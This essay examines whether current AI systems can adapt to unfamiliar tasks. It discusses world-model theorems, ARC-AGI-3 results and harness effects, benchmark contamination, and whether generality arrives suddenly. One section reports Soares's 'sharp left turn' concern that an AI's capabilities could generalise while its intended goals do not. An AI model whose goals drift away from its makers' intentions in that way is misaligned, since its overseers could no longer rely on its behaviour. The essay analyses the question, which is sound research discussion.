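An agent that achieves 90 per cent of the best possible success rate on goals of 101 steps has a model that estimates the probability of an even-chance event to within about 7 percentage points. The same bound applies to an agent that achieves only 10 per cent of the best possible rate, but on goals of 901 steps. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the bound for both agents is about 0.005, so either could behave as though the event never happens. An agent can therefore be very competent on average even if its model leaves out a one-in-a-thousand disaster.

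The theorem gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in understanding. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have any world model that an observer could recover from its policy. It can act perfectly if it knows which action is most likely to work, without knowing how likely. Longer goals require a more accurate world model, but the requirement grows gradually. For an event with an even chance, the bound on the error in the estimated probability, even for a perfect agent, is 0.71 with two sub-goals and 0.5 with three, and neither rules out any estimate. After that, halving the bound takes about four times as many sub-goals.

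To test agents that break the theorem's assumptions, Richens and colleagues trained some in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal length they tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing. The average error of the recovered models still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This is encouraging, but a 20-state environment is much simpler than a power plant.

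Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. This is true in the sense that a good enough policy must contain the information in a world model, but the agent need not use a model to plan. A huge table with the right action for every goal would also satisfy the theorem. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is surprisingly ambiguous, and that even an action policy can count as implicitly containing one. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't observe everything.

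Richens and colleagues infer from the two theorems that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. A plant operator who knows how each action affects the plant can plan for any goal there, even without knowing which of two simultaneous readings causes the other. But if someone tampers with one reading, the operator needs to know whether the other will change too. Both theorems concern agents that succeed without further training, so they describe what an agent must already know, whereas an agent in a truly unfamiliar plant would have to learn it.

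### Exploration, memory and a goal that still applies

An agent has to explore to find this out, and its choice of experiments can matter more than their number. If one of 1,024 sections of pipe is leaking, checking them in order takes about 512 tests on average. If a pressure test at the midpoint of the remaining pipe shows which half contains the leak, ten tests are enough. Exploration is therefore a matter of degree, measurable by how much an agent learns from each trial and the resources and risk each trial involves.

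*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists curiosity, meaning exploration without an external reward, as a separate requirement. But an agent can also explore because it expects the information to earn it more reward later. Curiosity may be a good substitute for that expectation when nobody can tell in advance what will be useful, but that doesn't make it indispensable.

An agent can use a discovery later only if it changes something that lasts, such as the strengths of the connections in a neural network, the text a language model is working from, or a notebook. If a valve sticks once in a thousand openings, a system that remembers only the last 100 openings will have no record of a failure about 90 per cent of the time. Capacity also matters. If Apprentice has room for only ten skills, it will never catch up with Catalogue, even if it learns a new one every day. Neural networks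 can lose skills even when they have room for more, because training on a new task often overwrites what they learned from an old one. This is called catastrophic forgetting.

Good memory also involves revising old knowledge. Bakshi calls this layered learning and contrasts it with training a system once. An operator who discovers that valve seven drains coolant can look again at last month's odd temperature readings and realise what caused them. A system that only adds the discovery to a list would miss the connection. Memory therefore varies in at least three ways: how much it holds, how long it lasts, and how far new experience can change the meaning of old experience.

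Finally, the agent needs a goal that still applies in the new setting. If its goal is to keep gauge three at 50, and the new plant has no gauge three, it can't work out what to do by learning more about the plant. The goal of supplying steady power to the town carries over better, but even that becomes unclear if the residents have left and the plant now supplies a national grid. In 2011 Peter de Blanc used the term "ontological crisis" for a related problem, in which an agent replaces its model of the world but its goal is still defined in terms of the old one. This difficulty doesn't arise in the world-model theorems, because Richens and Everitt keep the reward function fixed and the 2025 theorem defines every goal in terms of states the environment already has.

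A goal can carry over partly, if it still ranks most outcomes but not all. If it ranks none of them, there is no standard by which the agent could adapt well or badly. This requirement can therefore be partly met or fail completely, whereas variety, world models, exploration and memory can all be a little better or worse. Bakshi also lists the ability to generate one's own goals as a condition of general intelligence. This seems unnecessary for adaptability. An engineer who takes over an unfamiliar plant on someone else's instructions can adapt to it well, provided the instructions make sense there.

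### Whether scale can supply these abilities

In the self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) argues that larger models and more data aren't enough. He calls a system adaptive to the extent that it performs competitively on diverse tasks without tunable hyperparameters set by people. A hyperparameter is a choice the designers make, such as the depth of a network or the size of its learning steps. Kriuk accepts that no system without human-set hyperparameters exists yet.

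According to Kriuk, scale has greatly widened the range of tasks that systems cover. It has helped less with autonomy, because people still write prompts and choose how to fine-tune models. It has contributed "essentially nothing" to structural adaptation, because a transformer with 70 billion parameters remains a transformer even when a decision tree, a simple sequence of yes/no questions, would suit the problem better.

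The distinction between range and autonomy is useful because a system like Catalogue can cover a great deal and adapt to nothing. But Kriuk's definition doesn't capture this distinction. Catalogue needs no tuning, so it would count as fully adaptive on any test drawn from its thousand skills. The point about decision trees is also weak. A language model can write a program that builds a decision tree, just as a person can draw one without their brain turning into one. Treating prompts as hyperparameters would also wrongly imply that an engineer is less adaptable if someone has to tell them which plant to run.

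Kriuk also argues that AI has become more dependent on people as it has scaled, because far more people build and operate a leading model in 2026 than worked on a narrow model in 2016. But the newer model does far more, so human effort per task would be a fairer comparison, and he gives no figures for that.

Bakshi proposes 23 constraints on general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. They include connecting symbols to things in the world, causal reasoning, having a body, and taking part in institutions. He examines six in depth and describes the other 17 as candidates. He argues that none of the 23 reduces to any other, so no single advance in architecture, and no amount of scaling alone, can produce general intelligence.

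Bakshi bases this on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that economics doesn't reduce to physics. Money can consist of coins, paper or computer records, so no physical description picks out all money and nothing else. Bakshi acknowledges that he is extending the argument by analogy. But he draws a conclusion about causes from an argument about descriptions. A faster computer can improve both weather forecasts and chess play, even though neither skill reduces to the other. If anything, Fodor's point suggests that very different mechanisms could produce the same ability, which gives little reason to rule out any particular one.

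The list is also less independent as evidence than it appears. Bakshi started with 30 candidates and merged or dropped those he judged derivable from others, so it is unsurprising that the remaining ones look irreducible. He recognises that humans are the only available example of general intelligence, which makes it hard to distinguish what any intelligence would need from what people happen to have.

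As evidence that progress doesn't carry over, he cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues, in which gains from reinforcement learning often vanished outside the training domain. The study shows that transfer can fail, but not that it must. He also states that advances in language models haven't improved robot control. RT-2 is a counterexample. Google DeepMind trained this single model on web text, images and robot movements in 2023, and the web data helped the robot respond to objects and instructions that were missing from its robot training.

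Bakshi's predictions are more valuable than his philosophical argument because evidence could prove them wrong. For example, he predicts that progress in connecting symbols to the world won't transfer to causal reasoning, and he would abandon this prediction if scores on the two rose and fell together across different families of models. But the scores could also move together because of a common cause, such as better training data, so a clearer test would be to improve one ability in a single model and measure the other before and after.

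## How well current AI systems adapt to unfamiliar tasks

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, tests adaptability directly by putting a system in an environment it has never met and counting the actions it needs to do well there. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent. By September 2026, one system had scored 99.9 per cent, though that figure depends heavily on how the test counts success and on the software around the model.

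### Games without instructions

Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning, and has to find out by acting. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

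The designers wanted the games to require very little prior knowledge. Players need basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can block one another, but the games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, not even green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, the designers tested whether one program could solve both while being at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. The designers also aimed for levels that random play would solve at most once in 10,000 attempts, though a game's first level could be easier.

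For each level a system completes, its score is

(h / a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the system took. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100, it scores 1 per cent for that level. An unfinished level scores nothing, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first carries 1/15 of the weight and the last 5/15. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, which can't make up for unfinished levels. Only actions count, so a system can think for as long as it likes between them. It can't try everything, however, because the foundation stops a run that uses five times the human median for a level.

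Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them completed every level at first sight. Humans as a group can therefore solve 100 per cent of the games, but one person could not necessarily solve them all. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed a level, which leaves out everyone who failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

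Those 25 public games are easier than the rest. The foundation keeps back 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. Official scores come from the semi-private set.

### Scores from March to September 2026

| Date of result | Model | Harness | Semi-private score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
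| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls how much of its own past the model can see. The 0.50 per cent comes from the April revision of the launch paper, and the best models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored lower. For scale, a system that finished only the first of five levels and took five times as many actions as the baseline would score (1/5)² × 1/15, or about 0.27 per cent.

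OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8 per cent until late July, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent. Opus 5 also completed five public games that no earlier model had beaten, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model translated puzzles into algebra and worked out equations for reflections without prompting.

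ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported both of Astra's scores in September. The score of 62.7 per cent probably means that Astra played efficiently but failed many levels, rather than that it completed every level with about 26 per cent more actions than people took. The foundation found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's rules. It had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even in games they could solve. With the Provider Adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average.

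Blind search can't explain Astra's efficiency. In a preview competition in 2025, the two leading entries mostly tried as many actions as they could in the hope of finding a winning combination, and they scored 12.58 and 6.71 per cent. Astra kept notes in a compact notation it had made up, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves it planned next. When ARC Prize let it write and run code in a different harness, it built models of the games. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route-finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked the program's predictions against what happened. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that succeeds at long enough goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, and part of Astra's model was visible in its notes and code.

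Astra used actions efficiently, but it cost much more per game than the human testers did. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation estimates that it paid the testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

### Where the adapting happens

Astra had the same weights in both harnesses, so it had learned the same things in training. The harnesses differed in what the model could keep from one move to the next. The Standard harness let Astra carry forward notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserved its private reasoning between moves and condensed long histories into summaries (compaction).

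ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looked for where the two models went wrong by comparing their reasoning with a written strategy for each public game. In July, OpenAI studied GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and concluded that much of the model's confusion came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again using only a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A frame contains 4,096 cells, so if each cell takes one character, the history could hold about 42 frames.

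The power plant would be hard to learn if a new operator took over after every turn of a valve and inherited a log of recent settings but not the reasons for them. Sol had been tested under similar conditions. When OpenAI retained Sol's reasoning and used compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced only a sixth as much text.

The model therefore seems to do most of its adapting to a particular game during play, in the record it builds up. Training must have given it the ability to build and use that record, but the ability was much less effective when the record kept disappearing. In the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent, depending on its reasoning setting. In the Provider Adapter, it never scored below 96.7 per cent, even with reasoning set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*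 notes that this is 34 points above the best Standard score. Retained private reasoning can't easily explain the high score at "none", because that setting should leave little reasoning to retain. A fuller history of the game may have mattered more.

Some of the disagreement about these scores concerns what the test is for. ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that a standard setup makes comparisons between models fair, The Decoder reported. Before the launch, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had also listed memory among the abilities the new test would require, and a harness that manages memory does part of that work for the model. But a person's memory is part of the person, and customers use AI systems with these features switched on. The Provider Adapter score is therefore better evidence of what the whole system can adapt to, while the Standard scores are better evidence of progress between models. Many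 news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which mixes the two kinds of score and exaggerates the progress.

A harness can also contain strategies that people devised, so that people do some of the adapting. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of another game, but on a different game the model scored 0 with or without it, so the strategies evidently suited some games and not others. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that critics say Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation, which would be a similar problem. But the Provider Adapter features that ARC Prize describes preserve and condense what the model has already worked out, and contain no advice about the games.

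Software developers have since reported near-perfect scores with other models. Strands Agents, for example, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with the Strands harness, compared with an official score of 30.16 per cent. If the model does as well with that harness on unseen games, much of the ability was already in the model before Astra appeared. But the foundation doesn't normally verify scores that developers submit with their own harnesses, and only tests on games the developers had never seen could show that the harness contributed no solutions.

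### What a system keeps from one task to the next

A language model can learn during use in two ways. It can draw on new information in its context window, the text it can consider at one time, or someone can change its weights by training it further. Learning in context can start from a single observation, but what the model learns is lost when the session ends unless something saves it. Changes to the weights last, but they can damage older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

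ARC-AGI-3 mostly tests learning in context. The Standard harness keeps a model's notes for only one game, and playing doesn't change the weights of a commercial model such as Astra. A lesson from one level can therefore help on the next, but success in one game won't necessarily make the next game easier. Human testers attempted about nine games in a session and could carry over general lessons, such as trying every key first, so the comparison favours people in this respect.

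One AI system can pass on what it has learned to another through written notes, without anyone retraining the second system. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) had an agent running on GPT-5.6 play all 25 public games and write manuals for them. An agent running on a different model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, then used the manuals and scored 96.42 per cent. But a game is no longer an unfamiliar task for an agent that has a manual for it. The manuals would be evidence of adaptability only if they also helped with games they didn't describe.

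The other method, changing the weights, did well in earlier ARC competitions. ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark, consisted of static puzzles in which a solver inferred a rule from a few pairs of grids. In 2024, systems that trained further on each puzzle before answering reached 53.5 per cent on its private set. Among the 2025 entries that ARC Prize honoured, SOAR retrained a language model on records of its own searches for solutions and solved up to 52 per cent. CompressARC, which had no earlier training, trained a network on one puzzle at a time to find a short description of that puzzle, and solved between 20 and 34 per cent.

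CompressARC relies almost entirely on its inductive bias, a preference for short descriptions. It solved at least a fifth of the puzzles, which suggests that this bias suits puzzles that people design. It solved only about 4 per cent of the harder ARC-AGI-2, so the bias alone was not enough for most of those puzzles. Claude Opus 5 later scored 97.5 per cent on the first benchmark and 90.4 per cent on the second. The two methods aren't directly comparable because Opus 5 had vastly more earlier training, but its scores show that a system can do very well on such puzzles without training afresh on each one.

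None of these experiments shows continual learning in the stronger sense, where a system keeps acquiring new skills over months and retains the old ones. SOAR's weights changed, but its score measures only how well it solved one family of puzzles. Compaction helps a system play a long game, but a summary omits details, and an operator may need one that seemed unimportant a month ago. The Apprentice in the earlier example learns a skill a day and forgets none, which requires more than the ability to master one new game from scratch.

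### Contamination and flawed tests

Landgrebe and Smith object that rising benchmark scores are poor evidence of general ability, because tests contain errors and their answers leak into training data (contamination). Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models had scored near 80 per cent. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. It found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

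Tests that reject correct work make a model look worse than it is, while leaked answers make it look better. A model is also more likely to pass an overly narrow test if it has seen the one solution the test accepts. The auditors deliberately chose problems that had caused trouble, so the 59.4 per cent figure isn't the error rate of the whole benchmark.

A later benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, included code that wasn't public. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on it at release, while comparable models scored above 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith find the contrast striking but concede that the new problems were also longer and harder, so the gap doesn't measure contamination. Their better evidence is a study in which researchers masked wrong answers in multiple-choice questions and commercial models guessed the missing text. A model could hardly do that from subject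 knowledge alone. They also cite a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no existing method reliably detects every form of contamination.

Hidden, interactive tests avoid some of these problems. At least two people completed each ARC-AGI-3 game, so low scores can't be explained by impossible games. The semi-private games are not on the web, so a model can't have picked up their solutions there. But the foundation acknowledges a small risk of leaks, because testing a commercial model means sending it the games.

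Making a test interactive does little to prevent a system from succeeding by memorization. The games always respond to the same moves in the same way, so a list of winning moves works every time. The foundation released a program that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves. A high score on those games, such as Bedi's, is therefore weak evidence of adaptation unless the reader knows how the system prepared. Academic researchers often have to use the public games anyway. *Schema* (2026), which studies how agents can discover the rules of unknown environments by writing programs, uses all 25 of them because the foundation doesn't release the others for general academic use.

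Practice on similar problems is harder to rule out. The foundation found signs of it with Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier ARC benchmark. That benchmark stores colours as numbers, and neither the prompt nor the puzzle specified which number stood for which colour, yet the model's reasoning correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The model may then do well on hidden puzzles because it has practised on very similar versions of nearly all of them.

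The foundation responded by giving the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 different rules from the public ones. Developers could still train models on large numbers of instruction-free games of their own, and the rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent doesn't show whether anyone did. Astra's notes are evidence against simple recall, since a model replaying a remembered solution would have little need to work out what each object does. But practice on other games might teach a model to do this, so the notes aren't evidence against practice.

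Chollet's measure divides by experience, so ranking Astra against people requires knowing how much relevant practice each had. Prior practice is not an objection if the question is only whether Astra can cope with new games of this kind, but it is an objection to inferring that Astra would cope equally well with a power plant. Success in a less similar setting would help support that inference. OpenAI cites GPT-5.6 Sol's success in a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a commercial game released after Sol's training data ended. This is one success in a sequel to an older game, so it is suggestive at most.

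### Problems without a set goal

At Astra's launch, OpenAI president Greg Brockman suggested that people might look back on it as the model that marked the arrival of artificial general intelligence, Live Science reported. ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but declined to call Astra a general intelligence because the games it played have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals.

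The games also leave out most of what makes the power plant dangerous. Some let the player undo a move, and human testers could restart a level at any time. A mistake uses up actions, but it doesn't permanently block the rest of the game. The 99.9 per cent result is therefore evidence that Astra can perform well with a limited number of trials, but it is almost no evidence about whether Astra can avoid mistakes it can't recover from. The rules also contain no chance, so a system never has to estimate probabilities, such as how often a valve sticks.

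In the spring, *ARC-AGI-3* argued that reasoning models can automate a field if they already know enough about it and the field provides an exact check on their answers. It judged that machines were still far from adapting efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation. Astra's performance doesn't contradict that judgment, because working out the rules of a small game is much easier than overturning the ideas of a whole field. Even the games provide a clear check, since reaching the next level shows the model that it has found the goal.

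Mathematics often provides an equally clear sign of success. A conjecture may be extremely hard to prove, but it states what the solver has to establish, and others can check the proof. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8 per cent on the puzzle games, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem.

Much research has no such target. An engineer knows at once that something is wrong when a program crashes, but an experiment can run perfectly and still answer a question that wasn't worth asking. The games can't test for this kind of failure, and ARC Prize is still exploring how future benchmarks might evaluate open-ended innovation.

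## Whether generality arrives at a threshold

Between March and September 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness rose from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent. A rise that fast could mean that an AI system had crossed the generality threshold, or only that AI was improving quickly at puzzle games. A system that had crossed it should also be able to learn tasks very different from puzzle games, such as running an unfamiliar power plant.

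### Three things called a threshold

A threshold can be a property that something either has or lacks. An electric circuit is either closed or open, and a lamp stays dark even if its circuit is nearly closed. A threshold can also be a mark on a continuous scale, such as the pass mark in an exam. A student who scores 50 per cent knows hardly more than one who scores 49, and the examiners could have chosen a different mark. Or a threshold can be a point where consequences change. A river rising a centimetre an hour floods a town when it tops the levee, although the last centimetre was like all the others. That point depends on the levee as well as the river, so the town can move it by building a higher levee.

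Discussions of AI often confuse human-level ability, generality and the singularity threshold. "Human level" is a mark on a scale. *General intelligence* describes generality as "significantly more generally applicable than chimpanzee cognition", which is also a matter of degree, and warns that it need not come with roughly human performance. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* notes that the usual linear scale places narrow AI below people, even when it outperforms them at its own task, because it can do few others. A system could climb that scale one task at a time. The singularity threshold is a point where consequences change, so it depends on how hard AI research is as well as on how capable the AI is.

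Only an all-or-nothing property would justify the inference that a system past the threshold can adapt to every kind of problem.

### The case for a binary property

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* uses two analogies to argue that some important capabilities are all-or-nothing, and that reality may allow only one way of having them. One is Turing-completeness, the ability of a set of rules to carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. A system that falls just short of it can't run some programs at all, however long it has. The other is probability theory, where a few simple requirements on consistent reasoning lead only to the standard rules.

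The author then argues that people have this kind of capability. They can model any mathematical object, and they cope with complicated systems by treating many parts as one thing, for example by thinking of many traders as a market.

The essay's other argument is that any agent in a world larger than its mind needs this ability, but dogs live in such a world and manage with a limited stock of concepts. Probability theory is also a poor model for an all-or-nothing property, because real reasoners follow its rules only approximately, some more closely than others.

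A commenter, cfoster0, objected that even very simple machines are Turing-complete, so if generality were like Turing-completeness, the neural networks of 1995 might already have had it. The author replied that general intelligence is a planning algorithm that requires Turing-completeness but is distinct from it, and that this algorithm can immediately use any concept the agent has just formed in a plan. For example, someone who has lost all memory of tic-tac-toe might read the rules and have an hour to think. They will probably work out that the centre square is valuable before they imagine a single game, and will then easily beat an opponent who moves at random.

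The example describes a real ability, but it doesn't show that the ability is all-or-nothing. The author says the ability inherits this feature from Turing-completeness, but an ability can vary by degree even if its prerequisite is all-or-nothing. A runner has to be alive, which is all-or-nothing, yet some runners are much faster than others. Another commenter on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* objected that even Turing-completeness is binary only for a machine with unlimited memory, and that actual minds vary widely in how well they can model the world.

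A third commenter suggested a geometric series as a better analogy. If each idea leads on average to r further ideas, one idea eventually produces a total of

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

The total is 2 ideas when r is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8 and 10 when it is 0.9. At r = 1 the total has no limit, so a steady rise in r leads to a real break, but only if the series never ends. After 20 terms, the total is about 18 when r is 0.99, 20 when r is 1 and 22 when r is 1.01, so an agent with limited time would notice nothing unusual as r passed 1.

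The essay allows that a system could acquire generality some time before showing it. The general part of a new system might have little computing power, or older habits might override it most of the time, so the system would look much like one with no generality. The author thought that the language models of 2023 had none. A model told that the made-up word "vulpnftj" equals −1 could work out that 3 + vulpnftj is 2, but the author thought it was only filling a blank in a template it had learned in training. With enough templates, a model could handle almost any prompt without being able to make a new template. The author would not have counted success at a new game as proof of generality either, since the game might closely resemble familiar ones.

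The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied in the comments that universality may well be binary, but that the properties underlying it, such as the complexity and generality of a model's learned rules, should increase continuously. A system becomes universal when these pass a certain level, and nothing else has to change suddenly at that point. He thought it plausible that the models of the time were already universal, which would mean that AI crossed the threshold years ago and few people noticed.

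The author answered that a universal system could build new concepts on its own earlier ones, without waiting for experiments to correct it, so its progress would become self-sustaining. As evidence that existing data contain discoveries people have missed, the author cited AI systems that predict protein folding better than any method people had devised. But those systems are narrow, so they also show that finding such discoveries doesn't always take a general system. Shah added that AI already helps researchers make better AI, and he saw no clear reason why the new feedback loop should be much more powerful than the existing ones.

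### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), predicts a "sharp left turn", when AI systems start to work very well in domains far outside their training. He expects a system eventually to master physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most impressive feats. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so learning tends towards general competence. He doesn't assume that the system improves itself. He worries mainly that its good behaviour won't extend to the new domains, because no similar tendency leads it towards the goals its makers intended.

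If many kinds of training do lead to generality, that is a reason to expect it eventually, but not a reason to expect it to arrive suddenly. To argue that it would arrive suddenly, Soares relies on human evolution, which he calls the one real example of intelligence being developed.

### Humans and chimpanzees

The human brain has about three times the volume of a chimpanzee's, roughly 1,350 cubic centimetres against 400. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimated that it contains about 86 billion neurons, close to what she would expect in any primate brain that size. Yet people have been to the Moon, though evolution did not select them for rocket engineering. Soares infers that a fairly small change in a mind can greatly extend its abilities, and notes that people now far outperform other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity.

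But people had modern brains long before they led on those measures. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and the first manned balloon flight was in 1783, so for more than 99.9 per cent of human history an ordinary pigeon could fly higher and faster than any person could go. Human flight became possible in the eighteenth century because knowledge had grown, so the example shows consequences changing long after any change in the brain.

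In cfoster0's account, language and culture made the difference by letting people combine abilities that many animals share. An experiment published in 2007 by the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues gives this some support. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged about two and a half. Both groups solved about 68 per cent of the problems about space, quantity and cause. The children solved about 74 per cent of the problems that involved learning from others or understanding their intentions, and the chimpanzees solved about half as many. Adults would do much better than chimpanzees on both kinds of problem, but by then they have had years of help from their culture.

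The geometric series also shows how culture could produce a large gap without a new mental faculty. Suppose each generation invents one skill and passes on a share s of all its skills. The number of skills then levels off at 1/(1 − s). That is 2 skills if half survive each generation, 10 if 90 per cent do, and 100 if 99 per cent do. A species that became somewhat better at teaching could therefore end up with ten times as many skills.

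The *Least Forgiving Take* argues that the two explanations don't conflict, because a species can't have language and culture unless it already has the general algorithm. That makes them almost impossible to separate by comparing living species. Chimpanzees have simple traditions, such as ways of using tools that differ between groups, which suggests that culture comes in degrees. The species that might have filled the gap between chimpanzees and humans are extinct. Fossil skulls of *Homo erectus* show brain volumes from about 600 to more than 1,100 cubic centimetres, but nobody can test what the species could learn.

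Soares mentions another common reply, that natural selection was not a very intelligent designer. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed this argument in 2018. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, so that ability could grow quickly once selection began to favour it. AI companies select for useful abilities at every stage, so they should produce the intermediate systems that evolution skipped. Soares names these objections without answering them in his essay.

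If culture explains the human advantage, language models have already received much of it by training on human writing, and a second leap of the same kind may not be available. On the other hand, AI systems can pass on what they learn with almost no loss by copying files, which means s is close to 1 in the simple model. That would be a reason to expect rapid progress, but not to expect an all-or-nothing property.

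### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Language models offer many more examples than evolution does. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Versions of GPT-3 with up to several billion parameters could hardly do three-digit addition, while one with 13 billion did much better. Dozens of tasks showed a similar pattern.

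A score can rise suddenly without a sudden change in the model. Suppose a task has 20 necessary steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^20. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for 1,000 steps.

| Reliability per step | Completes 20 steps | Completes 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | Almost never |
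| 90% | 12% | Almost never |
| 95% | 36% | Almost never |
| 99% | 82% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 37% |

Someone who saw only the middle column might conclude that the system gained a new ability between 90 and 99 per cent reliability, while testing it on 1,000 steps would put the change later. Learning to notice mistakes can also produce an apparent jump in ability. If a system with 90 per cent reliability catches and corrects half its errors, it becomes 95 per cent reliable, and its success rate on the 20-step task triples.

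In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that emergent abilities might be a "mirage" of this kind. They found that more than 92 per cent of the examples of emergence in one large collection of tests came from two scoring methods that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many characters were wrong, it improved smoothly with model size. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

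Later work shows that scoring doesn't fully explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tests, including school mathematics problems, models stayed near chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. On others, such as trivia questions, they improved from the start. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that training a model further on a task made the ability appear in weaker models. They could sometimes use this to predict when the ability would appear without the extra training.

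The *Least Forgiving Take* compares the arrival of generality to "grokking", in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly becomes able to solve new ones. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied this in 2023 in a small network that learned addition on a clock face with 113 hours. They found that the mechanism for doing the sums had grown gradually, and that the sudden improvement came late, as the network discarded what it had memorised. This fits the essay's description of machinery that forms before its effects are visible. But the network learned only one kind of sum, and researchers who knew what to measure could have anticipated the improvement.

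### What the trend lines can show

One might expect two measures of AI progress to reveal a threshold. The research group Epoch AI combines results from dozens of benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The index has risen in nearly straight lines, while time horizons have grown exponentially.

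By Epoch's figures, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time of the horizon at 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days since 2019. By May it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which Claude Mythos Preview had already reached. METR's graph therefore can't show whether there has been a jump since then.

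*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that the two graphs are essentially the same picture on different scales. Epoch's index assumes that the score of a model with capability C on a benchmark of difficulty D is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With α set to 1, a score of 27 per cent puts a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 50 per cent puts it level and 88 per cent puts it two units above. These distances come from the curve, and other curves fit the data about as well. The order of the models is much more secure than the distances between them.

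METR uses a similar formula, with the logarithm of the time horizon in place of C, so each doubling of the horizon corresponds to only about 6 percentage points more of METR's tasks. The horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. In minutes, that increase was larger than all previous progress in AI combined, but it corresponded to about 8 percentage points more of the tasks. The data don't determine which measure gives the true size of the step.

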